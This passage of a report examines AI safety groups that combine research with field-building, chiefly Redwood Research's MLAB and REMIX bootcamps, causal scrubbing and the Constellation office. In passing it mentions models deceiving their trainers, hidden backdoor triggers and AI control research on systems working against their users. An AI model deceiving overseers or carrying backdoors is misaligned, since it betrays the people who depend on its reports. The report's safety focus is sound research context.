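# AI safety organizations that combine research with outreach and field-building

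## Why some AI safety groups combine research with field-building

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Several organizations that do this research also spend money and staff time helping other people do it. They teach courses, run bootcamps and workshops, and provide desks and computing power. This work is commonly called field-building, and it is meant to increase the number, skill or connections of the people working on a problem. Funders also call it capacity-building. Work on the problem itself, such as testing whether a language model will deceive the people supervising it, is called direct research or object-level work. Outreach is the part of field-building that addresses people who are not yet in the field, including the public and policymakers.

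An organization's own research might improve its field-building and correct mistakes in it, or the two activities might share only finances, some staff and a name. The difference matters to people who fund these groups or take their courses, but it is hard to find out which is true.

### What field-building looks like

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, teaches a typical course, the free online *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*. One cohort studied from July to October 2024. The cohort of November 2025 to February 2026 required about five hours a week, Edson wrote in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, an announcement CAIS sent to a mailing list of political scientists. Few of those readers were likely to become technical researchers, so the course is partly outreach.

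In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, ran MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp for people who might go on to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Workshops are shorter and teach less than a bootcamp. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, holds them so that researchers from different institutions can meet and compare their work. Constellation, also in Berkeley, runs an office where several safety organizations and visiting researchers work near each other.

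Finally, CAIS lends out a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs, the specialized processors used to train and run large AI models, and provides a team to support the users. According to CAIS's *compute cluster* page, many researchers outside industry cannot otherwise do advanced safety research, so CAIS lets them use the cluster for free.

Field-building and research overlap. CAIS's *Field Building* page lists its compute cluster alongside SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new ways of measuring AI risks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI systems. Most people would consider a test that other researchers use to be a research result, but it also serves the field, so an organization can list it under either heading.

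### The multiplier argument

Outreach and field-building take time and money that could go into research. The main reason for spending them this way is the multiplier argument, which holds that a researcher can produce more research by recruiting others than by doing it all herself. Suppose she spends two years recruiting instead of doing research. If she recruits one person who is as productive as she is, stays for 30 years and would not otherwise have joined the field, she has exchanged two years of research for 30.

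The ratio of 15 to one depends on these made-up numbers. In general, the expected gain is p × q × Δ, where p is the chance that the recruiting works, q is the recruit's productivity as a fraction of the recruiter's, and Δ is the number of research years that would not have happened otherwise. Recruiting beats research when this product is larger than the two years spent recruiting.

| Hypothetical recruit | Expected gain, in years of the recruiter's own research | Compared with two years of research |
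|---|---|---|
| Equally able, certain to join, 30 extra years | 30 | 15 times as much |
| A quarter as productive, certain to join, 30 extra years | 7.5 | 3.75 times as much |
| A quarter as productive, one chance in five of joining, 30 extra years | 1.5 | Three quarters as much |
| Equally able, certain to join, but would have joined a year later anyway | 1 | Half as much |

The argument depends on the value of the recruiter's own work, which affects q, and on how easy it is to persuade equally able people, which affects both p and Δ. An outstanding researcher has few equals to recruit, so her q will usually be low, and her time away from research means losing valuable work. A middling researcher may well find people better than herself. Someone who is easy to persuade may already have been on the way into the field, in which case p is high and Δ is close to zero.

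*The haste consideration*, an early statement of the argument that Matt Wage (2012) wrote for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, compares two lives. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then spend the rest of your life improving the world. In the second, you spend the two years persuading one person to improve the world, and then you stop. The essay stipulates that this recruit is at least as effective as you and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, so the second life does at least as much good as the first. This holds even if you would have gone on to recruit ten people in the first life, because the recruit in the second would then have to do something at least as good. The logic is sound, but its practical relevance depends on Wage's guess that most people could find and persuade such a person in less than two years, for which the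 essay gives no data.

The bottom row of the table has a counterpart in *Meta-EA Needs Models*, an essay in dialogue form about outreach in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good). The essay estimates that creating a career yields 10 to 50 times as many years of work as speeding one up. One speaker begins by suspecting that the most able people would have joined the movement anyway. The other answers that some of them nearly missed it, for instance because the wrong friend might have introduced them to it. Unless an outreach programme's staff know whether it creates careers or speeds them up, their estimate of its value could be off by a factor of ten or more.

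The argument nevertheless influences a good deal of funding. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave more than $150 million in 2025. Some of the team's staff think many people now joining research organizations would do more good in field-building.

### The meta trap

Nothing in the multiplier argument limits it to the first recruiter. If two years of recruiting beat two years of research for her, they may do so for her recruit as well, and for the recruit's recruits. Eventually somebody has to do the research. In 2015 Peter Hurford, writing about effective altruism, called this danger the meta trap: a movement gets very good at spreading itself and neglects the work it wanted people for. ("Meta" was the usual word there for work one step removed from the actual cause.)

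Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, summarizes Hurford's case as five worries. A promotional organization is several steps removed from any real benefit, and the whole effort can fail if one step does. Such organizations may end up serving only their own growth. Supporting them lets people put off deciding which cause is best. At some point growth has to give way to the work itself. Good work may also be the best advertisement, as with the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose research attracted donors without much marketing.

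In Shah's example of a long chain, a central team helps local student groups, the groups persuade students to pledge part of their future income, the students later donate, and the charities spend the donations well. If each of these four steps has an 80 percent chance of succeeding (a figure chosen only for illustration), the whole chain succeeds about 41 percent of the time. Shah points out that the risk is smaller where one team supports many groups, since they are unlikely to all fail together.

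Shah, who was then running a local group and coordinating others, thought that chains of organizations compound other problems besides the risk of failure. If every organization in the chain slightly overestimates its effect, the one at the top greatly overestimates its own. Each may also focus on its own metric. A team that measures success by the number of large student groups can end up with groups that draw crowds with famous speakers and enrol people with only a mild interest.

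He also described several traps that do not depend on the chain. Organizations publish their average results, while a donor's next dollar often pays for the weakest of their activities. Organizations can also double count their impact. Suppose five of them each spend $1,000 on a woman called Alice, whose change of plans adds $2,000 of good. Each may correctly conclude that she would not have changed without its help, and so report a return of two to one, but together they have spent $5,000 to gain $2,000. The underlying difficulty is knowing what would have happened without a programme, and people who run programmes have a motive to imagine that alternative as bleak.

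Despite his worries, Shah thought most of these organizations deserved more money. In the discussion under his post, he applied those worries to a real estimate for a project that encouraged people to start local groups. Its organizers had put the value at between $187 and $1,270 per hour of staff time, but they had left out the hours of the people who started the groups. Counting roughly 20 hours for each group lowered the range to between $167 and $890, and after a further discount for optimism, Shah's own figure was about $200.

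In the same discussion, 80,000 Hours showed that surveys asking people what they would have done otherwise can also understate a programme's effect. Suppose three people have a 10, 80 and 90 percent chance of taking a pledge, and two programmes each add ten percentage points to everyone's chance. The first programme raises the third person's chance to 100 percent, and she pledges. She later reports that she would have pledged without it, which is true because the second programme would have reached her. The survey would therefore show no effect from the first programme, although it added 30 percentage points across the three people.

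Todd (2015), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had already given Hurford a more general answer in *Why we need more meta*. He accepted the arguments but denied that anyone was close to the trap. He estimated that less than 5 percent of the movement's resources went to meta work and thought the ideal was perhaps 10 to 20 percent. Hurford split his own donations evenly between meta work and direct work and offered that as an example to others. Todd replied that if the whole movement followed it, meta work would have to grow tenfold. One reader added up the budgets at the time and also got about 5 percent. These figures are of little use for judging AI safety now, because the budgets are from around 2014 and most of the money for direct work went to charities that GiveWell and similar evaluators recommended.

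The disagreement was partly about terminology. As Todd noticed, Hurford was mainly criticizing the promotion of effective altruism in the abstract, in the hope that recruits would later find something useful to do. Promoting a specific cause is different because the recruiter has already said what the work is. Most AI safety field-building is of this kind, and a bootcamp for alignment researchers is only a step or two removed from research. It can still fall into the other traps, such as double-counting, since two bootcamps and a fellowship can all claim credit for the same researcher, just as five charities can all claim credit for Alice.

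When Shah reviewed his post in 2021, he came to a similar view. He would now drop the word "meta" and ask whether a piece of work has a long chain and whether several organizations are pursuing the same outcome. He also thought that returns to such work were more likely to rise with scale than to fall. He thought the post's main weakness was that it never showed that any of the traps had happened. He felt more strongly than before about one complaint, which was that people working on the AI safety "pipeline" often asked him for an hour or two, and he doubted that their cost estimates included his time. He was no longer doing promotional work by then, so he was speaking as someone who received these requests, but this is one person's impression and he gave no figure.

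### Why doing both looks like a way out

A reader of Shah's original post suggested that a community may learn more from direct work than from promotion. Direct work might give better feedback, because people find out when an experiment fails or a proof has an error. It also leaves people with expertise they can use later. Another commenter thought that full-time promotional work was the hardest kind to do well because its feedback is slow and ambiguous. Neither offered data, but the point is plausible, so a research organization that also teaches appears to have an advantage over one that only teaches.

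When an organization does both research and field-building, the people who design its bootcamp can ask their research colleagues which skills are in short supply. If the graduates are poorly prepared, the organization can find this out when it tries to hire them. Its research may also attract better applicants than advertising would, as Hurford argues about GiveWell. And because some of its staff are always doing the work it recruits people for, the organization is unlikely to lose sight of what that work is. This report uses *discipline* to mean the ability of an organization's research to improve, correct or stop its field-building. The case for combining the two depends largely on whether that discipline exists.

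Research and field-building help each other only if someone carries information between them and someone has the authority to act on it. A research team and a training team can share a building and a funder for years without exchanging any useful information. A director may keep a popular course going because it brings in donations, regardless of what the researchers think of it.

Even when this discipline exists, it is not always good. An organization that teaches what its researchers believe will also teach their mistakes, and will tend to pick students who are inclined to share them. The feedback from research may also be poor. *Meta-EA Needs Models* criticizes outreach for having no explicit goals, but concedes that AI safety is not much better at producing concrete answers, though it argues that safety researchers can at least break the large questions into smaller ones. Researchers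 who cannot yet tell which research programmes are working can give teachers only limited guidance. Finally, as Shah pointed out, researchers who select and supervise trainees do less research, and an organization can easily overlook that loss when the time comes from its own staff.

Field-building groups can also get discipline from researchers outside the organization. MATS, which trains junior researchers and has no research agenda of its own, relies on mentors who work elsewhere. If outside researchers can correct a group's mistakes, then doing research in-house has to offer some benefit that they don't.

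### Five checks

The five checks below are original to this report. Each covers something an outsider could in principle observe, and each has a recognizable answer for a "shared budget only" organization, where research and field-building share little beyond a funder and a name.

The content check is whether the teaching changes when the research findings change. If an organization's researchers conclude that a technique does not work but its bootcamp still spends a week on it, the research is not informing the teaching. In a shared-budget organization, the syllabus would be the same if the research department closed. Updates to a syllabus are weak evidence of a link unless they came from the organization's own results, or came sooner because of them, since any competent teacher follows the literature.

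The question in selection is whether working researchers choose the participants and projects. Good criteria alone do not show whether they do. According to CAIS's *New Project Approval Form*, decisions about cluster access take into account the strength of a team's proposal and its earlier research output on the cluster. An administrator could apply that rule by counting papers, without the judgement a researcher could bring to it. Where research and field-building share only a budget, an operations team admits people on general promise and the researchers appear as guest speakers.

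The use check tests whether the organization hires the people it trains or builds on their work. If it does either, bad training hurts the organization itself. A shared-budget organization sends its graduates elsewhere and rarely reads their work, so a weak cohort does it no noticeable harm. However, hiring its own students is imperfect evidence that an organization trains them well, since it may have hired them because it already knew them and disliked interviewing strangers.

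The stopping check is whether a group has ever closed or changed a programme because of a research judgement. It is the most demanding of the five checks because closing a programme means losing jobs, grants and some pride, so a group that has done it on research grounds has shown that its researchers hold real power. The reason for the closure matters as much as the closure itself, since programmes in a shared-budget organization also end when the grant runs out or the manager leaves. A group that has never closed a programme may simply have run good ones, so the absence of a closure should count for less than a clear case of one.

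Another test is whether an organization reports the money, staff and results of its research separately from those of its field-building. Unlike the other tests, separate accounts do not improve teaching, but they let a donor see what a course cost and what it achieved. If the organization publishes only one total and one list of achievements, a celebrated paper can make a mediocre course look good for years, as one would expect where the two sides share only a budget. This test conflicts somewhat with the others, because the more closely an organization joins research and field-building, the harder it is to say what either one cost. For example, a researcher who supervises a trainee on a live experiment is doing both at once.

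## Redwood Research's bootcamps

Redwood Research started doing technical alignment research in 2021 and within months was preparing to teach it. It ran two rounds of MLAB, the ML for Alignment Bootcamp, in 2022. The following winter it ran REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, which brought junior researchers to Berkeley to work on Redwood's research questions. The people who designed these programs also led Redwood's research, and around the time of REMIX they were losing confidence in the kind of research they had invited its participants to do.

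### What MLAB taught

Redwood organized the first round with Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong. Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (November 2021) offered about 20 technically able effective altruists three weeks of training in January, with their expenses covered. Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy.

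Redwood Research reported in May 2022, when it announced a second bootcamp, that 28 people had taken part in the first. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a later summary, gives 40 participants and a launch in December 2021. Redwood's own figure is more reliable, since the organizers published it four months after the course. The larger number may come from the second bootcamp, which they were planning for about 40 people in August.

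Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week. They also had daily lectures and readings. The January schedule was roughly as follows.

| Part of the course | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Practised array programming in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks |
| Week 1 | Wrote a program that renders images; rebuilt ResNet, an image-recognition network, layer by layer; wrote optimization algorithms and a simple clone of part of PyTorch |
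| Week 2 | Rebuilt the language models BERT and GPT-2, trained them further on particular tasks, and examined GPT-2's internal workings |
| Week 3 | Split the training of a model across several processors; trained models by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards; did more work on the internals of language models |
| Week 4 (optional) | Did a project of their own and questioned alignment researchers |

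Shlegeris preferred having participants build small pieces of a system to having them read papers or replicate whole ones, because they could quickly find out whether each piece worked. Alignment took up little of the main curriculum, which surprised some participants. He thought alignment research on machine-learning systems needed mostly the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well learn the skills first and apply them to alignment later.

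In the first announcement, Redwood promised teachers who worked as engineers at alignment organizations. For the August round, it also considered teaching assistants who didn't yet know the material, provided they had a month free to study it. Max Nadeau, a Harvard student who became an assistant on the bootcamp, had three weeks to study. Teachers who learned the material only weeks earlier can still help people debug a neural network, because the right answer is known and the program fails if they get it wrong. Supervising original research is harder, and Redwood would soon need many people who could do it.

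Participants liked the course. After the January round, many said it was more useful than they expected, and several who had worried that they knew too much or too little found it worthwhile anyway. When Redwood asked August's participants how likely they were to recommend the programme to a friend or colleague, the average answer was 9.2 out of 10. These answers are good evidence that the teaching was pleasant and clear, but people can't know at the end of three weeks whether a course will make them better researchers. One person who took the summer course was impressed by its quality but got only a moderate amount out of it, and would have gained much more a year or two earlier. They also thought that such teaching might distract Redwood from its core mission.

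### Where MLAB's people went

Redwood hired three of the 28 January participants and three teaching assistants. It made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job outside alignment instead. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work immediately, which leaves roughly nine who could. If all four offers went to people in that group, Redwood tried to hire nearly half of them.

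Teaching at the bootcamps could lead to a research job at Redwood, as it did for Ryan Greenblatt. On a Redwood Research podcast with Greenblatt about the organization's history, Shlegeris recalled that Greenblatt had agreed to write material for MLAB and then teach it. Once Greenblatt arrived, they enjoyed working together, and Redwood moved him to research. He began with the theory of adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it to handle them. That work led nowhere, and he moved on to interpretability. He later did much of the work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, and is now Redwood's chief scientist.

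MLAB gave Redwood's leaders a reason to bring in Greenblatt, a talented stranger, and a chance to work with him before deciding what he should do, though they had not set it up to find a chief scientist. An ordinary job advertisement might have found him too. But if the bootcamp deserves even part of the credit for his joining, that justified much of the time Redwood's researchers had put into it. His hiring is an example of teaching benefiting research, and it doesn't show whether research improved the teaching.

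Other organizations also benefited. In the spring of 2023, a member of ARC Evals, a group testing AI models for dangerous capabilities that later became the independent organization METR, wrote that Redwood's community-building was the group's largest single source of hires, accounting for three employees and two people on trial. She counted people who had applied to Redwood or worked there as well as those who had attended MLAB or REMIX, so not all five came through the bootcamps. She called MLAB the best teaching she had ever experienced by a fairly wide margin, but warned that she was socially very close to Redwood and not really impartial. That closeness is less likely to have biased her count of hires than her praise. Five people from one source mattered a good deal to a small, new group, although some of them might have reached ARC Evals anyway, since it worked in the same office building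 as Redwood.

Nadeau's career illustrates the difficulty. He went to California for what he thought would be a three-day retreat, met someone there who offered him the teaching post, and stayed for six weeks. The post led to an internship at Redwood, for which he took a semester off, and he now works on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving. He describes the retreat as extremely random and a major acceleration of his career. He had already joined a group of Harvard students working on AI safety, so "acceleration" may be the right word. The retreat, the student group and MLAB could all have contributed to his career.

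Groups outside Redwood also adopted the curriculum. Organizers in Oxford planned a two-week version for about ten people, and Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised another version, based on MLAB, that required no machine-learning experience. ARENA, a training programme with no research agenda of its own, also reused the material.

### REMIX and the test that made it possible

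MLAB taught skills that many employers could use, while REMIX focused on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Redwood hoped that mature methods would let researchers distinguish a model that behaved well throughout training for the right reasons from one that behaved identically because it was deceiving its trainers.

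In October 2022 Redwood Research invited applications from people who could spend at least a month in Berkeley that winter. It expected to accept 30 to 50 people. Redwood paid participants for their time and covered their housing and travel. Applicants needed to know programming and linear algebra but didn't need experience in interpretability. Redwood wanted new explanations of model behaviour, mostly from GPT-2-small, a language model that was tiny by the standards of the time. It also wanted to train people, some of whom it might hire, and to practise running a large collaboration in case alignment research ever needed one.

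This work was modelled on a study Redwood's researchers had recently done of a simple behaviour in GPT-2-small. Given a sentence that begins "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2-small predicts "Bob". The researchers located the parts of the network that do this and described what each part contributes. When they removed the influence of this circuit, the network's predictions got surprisingly little worse, because other parts changed their behaviour to compensate, for reasons nobody understood.

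Redwood believed it could give such studies to dozens of newcomers because of a method called causal scrubbing. The field had previously lacked a clear standard for judging explanations, so Redwood had expected a large group's work to be unreliable. Causal scrubbing gave reviewers a test they could apply to everyone's results.

It works by taking an explanation literally. Suppose a researcher claims that one part of a network only keeps track of which name occurs twice in a sentence. If she is right, nothing else about the sentence matters to that part. She can therefore take the signal the part produces for one sentence and put in its place the signal it produces for another sentence that repeats the same name. The model's predictions should hardly change. In causal scrubbing, researchers make all the replacements that an explanation permits, throughout the network, and measure how much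 worse the model becomes. They can express the result as the share of the model's performance that survives:

share recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

L stands for loss, a measure of prediction error. L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_baseline is its loss when the researchers shuffle its outputs so that they no longer correspond to the inputs. For example, if these losses were 3, 6 and 8, the share recovered would be (8 − 6) / (8 − 3), or 40 percent, and the explanation would have left out more than half of what makes the model good at its task. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because a wrong explanation can score well by luck or because its errors cancel out. Redwood therefore told applicants that the method could reject explanations but not confirm them.

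The first week followed MLAB's format of pair programming with a prepared curriculum, but the content was almost entirely Redwood's own research. On Monday, participants would learn to take a network apart with Redwood's software. On Tuesday they would replicate known results about induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and on Wednesday they would use causal scrubbing to test an explanation of these heads. Thursday's exercise was on a small model trained to check whether brackets balance, and Friday's was on the study of Bob and Alice.

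After that, participants worked in small groups, where they investigated behaviours, presented their findings and criticized other people's. They could explore with any technique, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research submitted for internal review. Redwood told a prospective applicant that nobody needed to bring a research plan, since its staff would direct participants' research by default. Redwood also looked for team leaders among the participants. These leaders would arrive early to learn the tools, stay for about two months and advise the others on their research.

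Shlegeris estimated that the research would be worth the money and probably the organizers' time. But he admitted there were strong reasons to doubt this, because large groups rarely make progress together on such questions. The decision to go ahead therefore rested partly on what he called "more boring, capacity-building considerations", such as training people, which could justify REMIX even if the research disappointed.

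### How Redwood lost confidence in interpretability

In late 2022 Redwood's researchers used causal scrubbing to test explanations of model behavior that people had proposed over the years. Shlegeris remembers the scores as "pretty unimpressive". He and his colleagues had believed they understood some of what was happening in these models, and the scores made them less confident.

Greenblatt had reached a similar view through different work. He was studying how small language models, with two to four layers, decide whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". He chose this behaviour because it made a large difference to how well the models predicted text, whereas most researchers chose behaviours they expected to be easy to explain. He rewrote each model as a sum of terms, starting with the effect of individual words and adding corrections for more complicated interactions, and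 read a lot of random web text to see what each term was doing. He found many small rules, such as one that gave a word slightly more weight if it had a capital letter. But he found no short description that reproduced the model's predictions, and the only obvious way to reproduce them was to train another model.

This suggests why the scores were low. An experiment can correctly show that a mechanism affects a behaviour even if the mechanism accounts for only a small part of it. Greenblatt thought that people in the field often failed to ask how much of the behaviour the mechanism explained. He and Shlegeris had taken published papers to imply a deeper understanding than the evidence supported, though he acknowledged that they might have read the papers carelessly.

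Greenblatt says Redwood's leaders were already much more pessimistic about the programme's premise before REMIX. He said this years later, but the October 2022 announcement partly supports him. In it, Shlegeris worried that the field was practising "streetlight interpretability", looking for explanations where they were easiest to find. He guessed that the early results on "is" and "was" were more typical of language models than the tidy circuit for Bob and Alice. He still found new examples of the easy kind useful, but thought it quite possible that their value would fall after another ten or so.

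Yet Redwood told applicants in the same announcement that mechanistic interpretability was among the most promising ways to help prevent AI systems from taking over. The doubts may have grown considerably between October and the start of the main cohort, or Greenblatt may now remember them as stronger than they were. The announcement may also have sounded more optimistic than its writers were. Applicants who read all of it still had fair warning about the limits of the work.

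Shlegeris most clearly remembers a week during REMIX, probably in December 2022, when the participants were on holiday. He walked around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks and wondered whether mechanistic interpretability made sense and deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He thought about what it would mean to understand a model, and how badly they were doing on a straightforward reading of the scores. By his account, he became steadily more sceptical.

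He and Greenblatt also tried to name problems that researchers could solve only by understanding a model's internals. Most of the specific problems they considered seemed to have an easier solution that did not need human-readable explanations. In early 2023 they looked for cases where access to the internals would give a clear advantage over studying behaviour alone. To detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, they started with sophisticated methods related to causal scrubbing but found that simple ones worked better. This convinced them that researchers should always try the simplest method first.

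Shlegeris now says that Redwood should have stayed out of interpretability. He would rather have spent the time thinking about how AI would develop and what a safety plan would need. Greenblatt has no strong view on what they should have done, but he finds staying out a reasonable answer. Shlegeris's judgment is about the best use of Redwood's time, and it doesn't show that the field is worthless. Greenblatt's results came from very small models, and he acknowledges that they may not fully carry over to larger ones. Shlegeris thinks interpretability may still be good for reasons other than the ones that first attracted him. He also admits that he and Greenblatt differ in temperament from researchers such as Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. When a method falls short of its original goal, Shlegeris and Greenblatt tend to dwell on the failure, while Nanda looks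 for what the method can do and writes a paper about that.

### The critique of 2023

In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood, based partly on conversations with current and former staff. Part of it concerned the shared office and conflicts of interest with Redwood's main funder, and part criticized REMIX. The critics thought that many REMIX projects had failed for lack of adequate supervision, and that Redwood could have foreseen this. They also said that Redwood planned to pursue the agenda for no more than another six months, and asked whether it had been worth bringing in 30 to 50 junior people to work on it.

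Redwood's staffing numbers make the complaint about supervision plausible. Over the two years before the critique, Redwood had between six and 15 full-time researchers. If all 15 had supervised 30 participants and done nothing else, each would have had two. With ten researchers and 50 participants, each would have had five. Redwood planned to recruit team leaders from among the participants, which shows that it expected to be short of supervisors. People who had arrived a few weeks early could offer only limited advice on research that was difficult even for Greenblatt. However, the critics relied on confidential conversations and gave no count of projects or failures. Readers cannot judge how many participants felt poorly supervised, or who the critics were and what interests they had.

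Critics traced several of Redwood's problems to a shortage of senior machine-learning researchers. The most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI before joining, which they compared to having just finished a doctorate. Shlegeris had worked for three years as a software engineer and for two as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was very different. The critics thought more experienced people would have saved Redwood from an earlier failure, when it tried to use adversarial training to build a system that almost never continued a story with someone getting injured, and fell well short. They pointed out that hundreds of researchers had failed at similar problems for almost a decade.

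Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, disagreed with much of this. He replied that one could tell the same story in hindsight about any ambitious project that failed, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects, expecting them to fail. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but worked on it badly, taking several months to abandon approaches it should have dropped after one or two. He also considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning, though weaker at experiments. Some of the critics then revised their opinion of Shlegeris.

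Steinhardt knew the work at first hand, so his reply is well informed but not entirely detached. He answers the charge that Redwood's leaders lacked the ability to choose research problems, but he was discussing adversarial training, not whether 30 or more beginners had enough help. If anything, his point about slowness counts against REMIX, because a team that takes months to recognize that an approach isn't working is badly placed to tell dozens of trainees when to give up on theirs.

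Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, thought the organization's most important mistake had been to grow too quickly, before it had a clear idea of what research it wanted to produce. Two senior people at its main funder had warned him about this more than once, but he had worried that waiting would slow Redwood's learning and deny people the chance to contribute. He was talking about staff as well as trainees, but the admission fits REMIX closely. He disagreed with the critics' low opinion of the research, and considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant result so far.

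The participants' later careers don't settle the dispute. Gabriel Wu attended REMIX as a Harvard student, then applied for a summer internship at Redwood. He later ran the university's AI safety group and worked with the Alignment Research Center, and he now works on alignment at OpenAI. He considers the older students who noticed him and pressed him to apply for things, including REMIX, very important to his career. A month of poorly supervised research can still introduce someone to future colleagues and show them that they like the work. Redwood had said it ran REMIX both to recruit people and to explain language models, and the program may have done the first well and the second poorly.

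### Why the bootcamps stopped, and what replaced them

Redwood Research lists two rounds of MLAB on its website, in January and August 2022, and has no plans for another. It offers the curriculum on request, but has not explained on the site why it stopped running MLAB. Even before REMIX, a reader who asked whether there would be a third MLAB was told that Redwood had no concrete plans either way. REMIX did not become a regular programme either, although Redwood Research describes it as having run "for the first time" that winter, which suggests that a second round was expected.

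Redwood may have ended its bootcamps for several reasons. Its loss of confidence in interpretability would explain the end of REMIX, since Redwood had little reason to train people in research it was leaving, but not the end of MLAB, which mostly taught general engineering. Thomas's wish for a smaller and steadier organization would explain both. So would the loss of $6.6 million promised by the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money never arrived because the exchange collapsed in November 2022. By then other groups were also teaching from the MLAB curriculum, so Redwood could stop without depriving the field of the course. Nothing public shows which reason mattered most.

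Redwood's own research soon gave it another argument against large groups. Its first major project on AI control took about four months with an average of two or three people, and both Shlegeris and Greenblatt were struck by how quickly it went. Greenblatt thinks many projects slow down because they have too many people waiting for one another, and that a few people who take responsibility for everything often do better. REMIX was based on nearly the opposite premise, that Redwood should practise running research with dozens of people at once.

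Redwood now trains far fewer people and relies on others to find many of them. Adam Kaufman, for example, met Shlegeris at a retreat for Harvard and MIT students and applied to MATS. He did his MATS fellowship at Redwood, took time off from university and has worked at Redwood since. MATS organizes the programme, while Redwood's researchers supervise fellows on ongoing projects and find out whom they want to hire. Redwood can train a handful of people this way without running a training programme of its own.

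Shlegeris, now chief executive, encourages his staff to spend time on field-building and intends to do a fair amount himself. Greenblatt thinks people doing direct research should generally spend more time on field-building, because the two kinds of work complement each other. Both use their podcast to suggest research projects to listeners. One project would measure what a language model learns from a single example by training it further on that example and seeing what changes. Shlegeris thinks a curious person could start on this alone and might quickly find something interesting, although writing it up for others would be harder.

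Shlegeris, who tried to combine research and large-scale teaching in one organization, now thinks MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more safety research done. He finds it very unclear which was better, but says MATS has at the very least been competitive.

### Redwood on the five checks

Redwood does well on content, with one reservation. For the August MLAB it planned more systematic teaching on the internals of language models, explaining that its staff had spent much of the time since January doing their own research on them and had "a bunch more opinions now". A school with no researchers could have added the same topic later, from published papers. But most of the syllabus owed little to Redwood's findings. Asked how the ideal curriculum would differ for someone who wanted to work elsewhere, Shlegeris said not that much, and one of the syllabus's two designers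 had come from a programming school. The reservation is that Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe no change to REMIX when they became pessimistic that compares with the new programme Redwood started within months of getting encouraging results. Requiring participants to use causal scrubbing may have partly made up for this, since it put their explanations through the same harsh test that had disillusioned their teachers.

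Working researchers also helped select participants. Applicants to MLAB filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to one of the organizers, who included Shlegeris. REMIX used a similar process, with programming tests and an interview, and looked for what Redwood called "rigorous curiosity", a drive to think of every way a model might be doing something and rule them out by experiment. Redwood's staff directed the research by default, so they could also shape the projects. But MLAB strongly favoured people who wanted to work on alignment or another part of effective altruism. That made sense for a course intended to produce alignment researchers, but it also meant that few participants would arrive with reasons to doubt the organizers' general outlook.

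The strongest evidence for MLAB's usefulness is that Redwood hired from it straight away, even though a bad hire would have wasted its own researchers' time. Redwood could also judge people on weeks of shared work, which is better evidence than an interview. It is still unclear whether the six hires from January reflect good teaching or good selection, because MLAB admitted strong programmers and turned away many applicants. Some of those hired might have passed Redwood's tests without attending.

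Redwood's leaders changed their research agenda in response to their findings, faster than many academic groups would have. But there is no clear case in which the findings led them to stop a course. They let REMIX go ahead despite serious doubts about its premise, and they had decent reasons. They had made promises to participants, they were not certain the premise was wrong, and a month of hands-on work might have turned up something new. Shlegeris had also justified the programme partly as training, and the research could not refute that justification.

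Redwood never published separate accounts for the bootcamps. Shlegeris wrote that the research from REMIX would probably justify its cost, but gave no figure for either. The critics estimated that 25 to 30 percent of Redwood's spending had gone into expanding projects, including REMIX, before it had an agenda it was confident in. This was an outside guess that combined training with ordinary research. Redwood would have had trouble producing a better figure, because it paid REMIX participants to do research while teaching them how. It could at least have published how many people attended, how much it spent on them and which of their projects held up under causal scrubbing.

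## The Constellation office

Redwood's spending on training was also hard to trace because the same grants paid for its research and for Constellation, an office of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley that Redwood ran and shared with other organizations. By early 2023, people from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), OpenAI, and groups that mostly did outreach, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked there. Staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Redwood's main funder, worked there too.

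### Why a research group ran an office

*Director of Business Operations* (2026), a Constellation job advertisement, lists James Bregan and Nate Thomas, Redwood's former chief executive, as Constellation's co-founders. Neither seems to have publicly explained why a new research group took on so much space, but the space had obvious uses. Redwood needed desks for its researchers, and Constellation helped run both MLAB and REMIX.

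The anonymous critics of 2023, who had talked to people in and around the office, said Redwood had a more ambitious purpose for it, which was to influence AI companies by getting to know their researchers. If someone from OpenAI hears about a result over lunch from the person who produced it, Redwood doesn't need a famous paper to get the company's attention. The critics doubted this would be enough. They argued that even senior people can't always change a company's direction, as with the OpenAI staff who left in protest to found Anthropic.

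The office helped some of its neighbours. ARC Evals worked there while it was getting started, so it didn't have to find its own office. Gabriel Wu, the REMIX participant, lists the chance to visit Constellation among the things that mattered most to his career. An office full of experienced people can save a new group or a student months of contacting people they don't know.

### Where the money went

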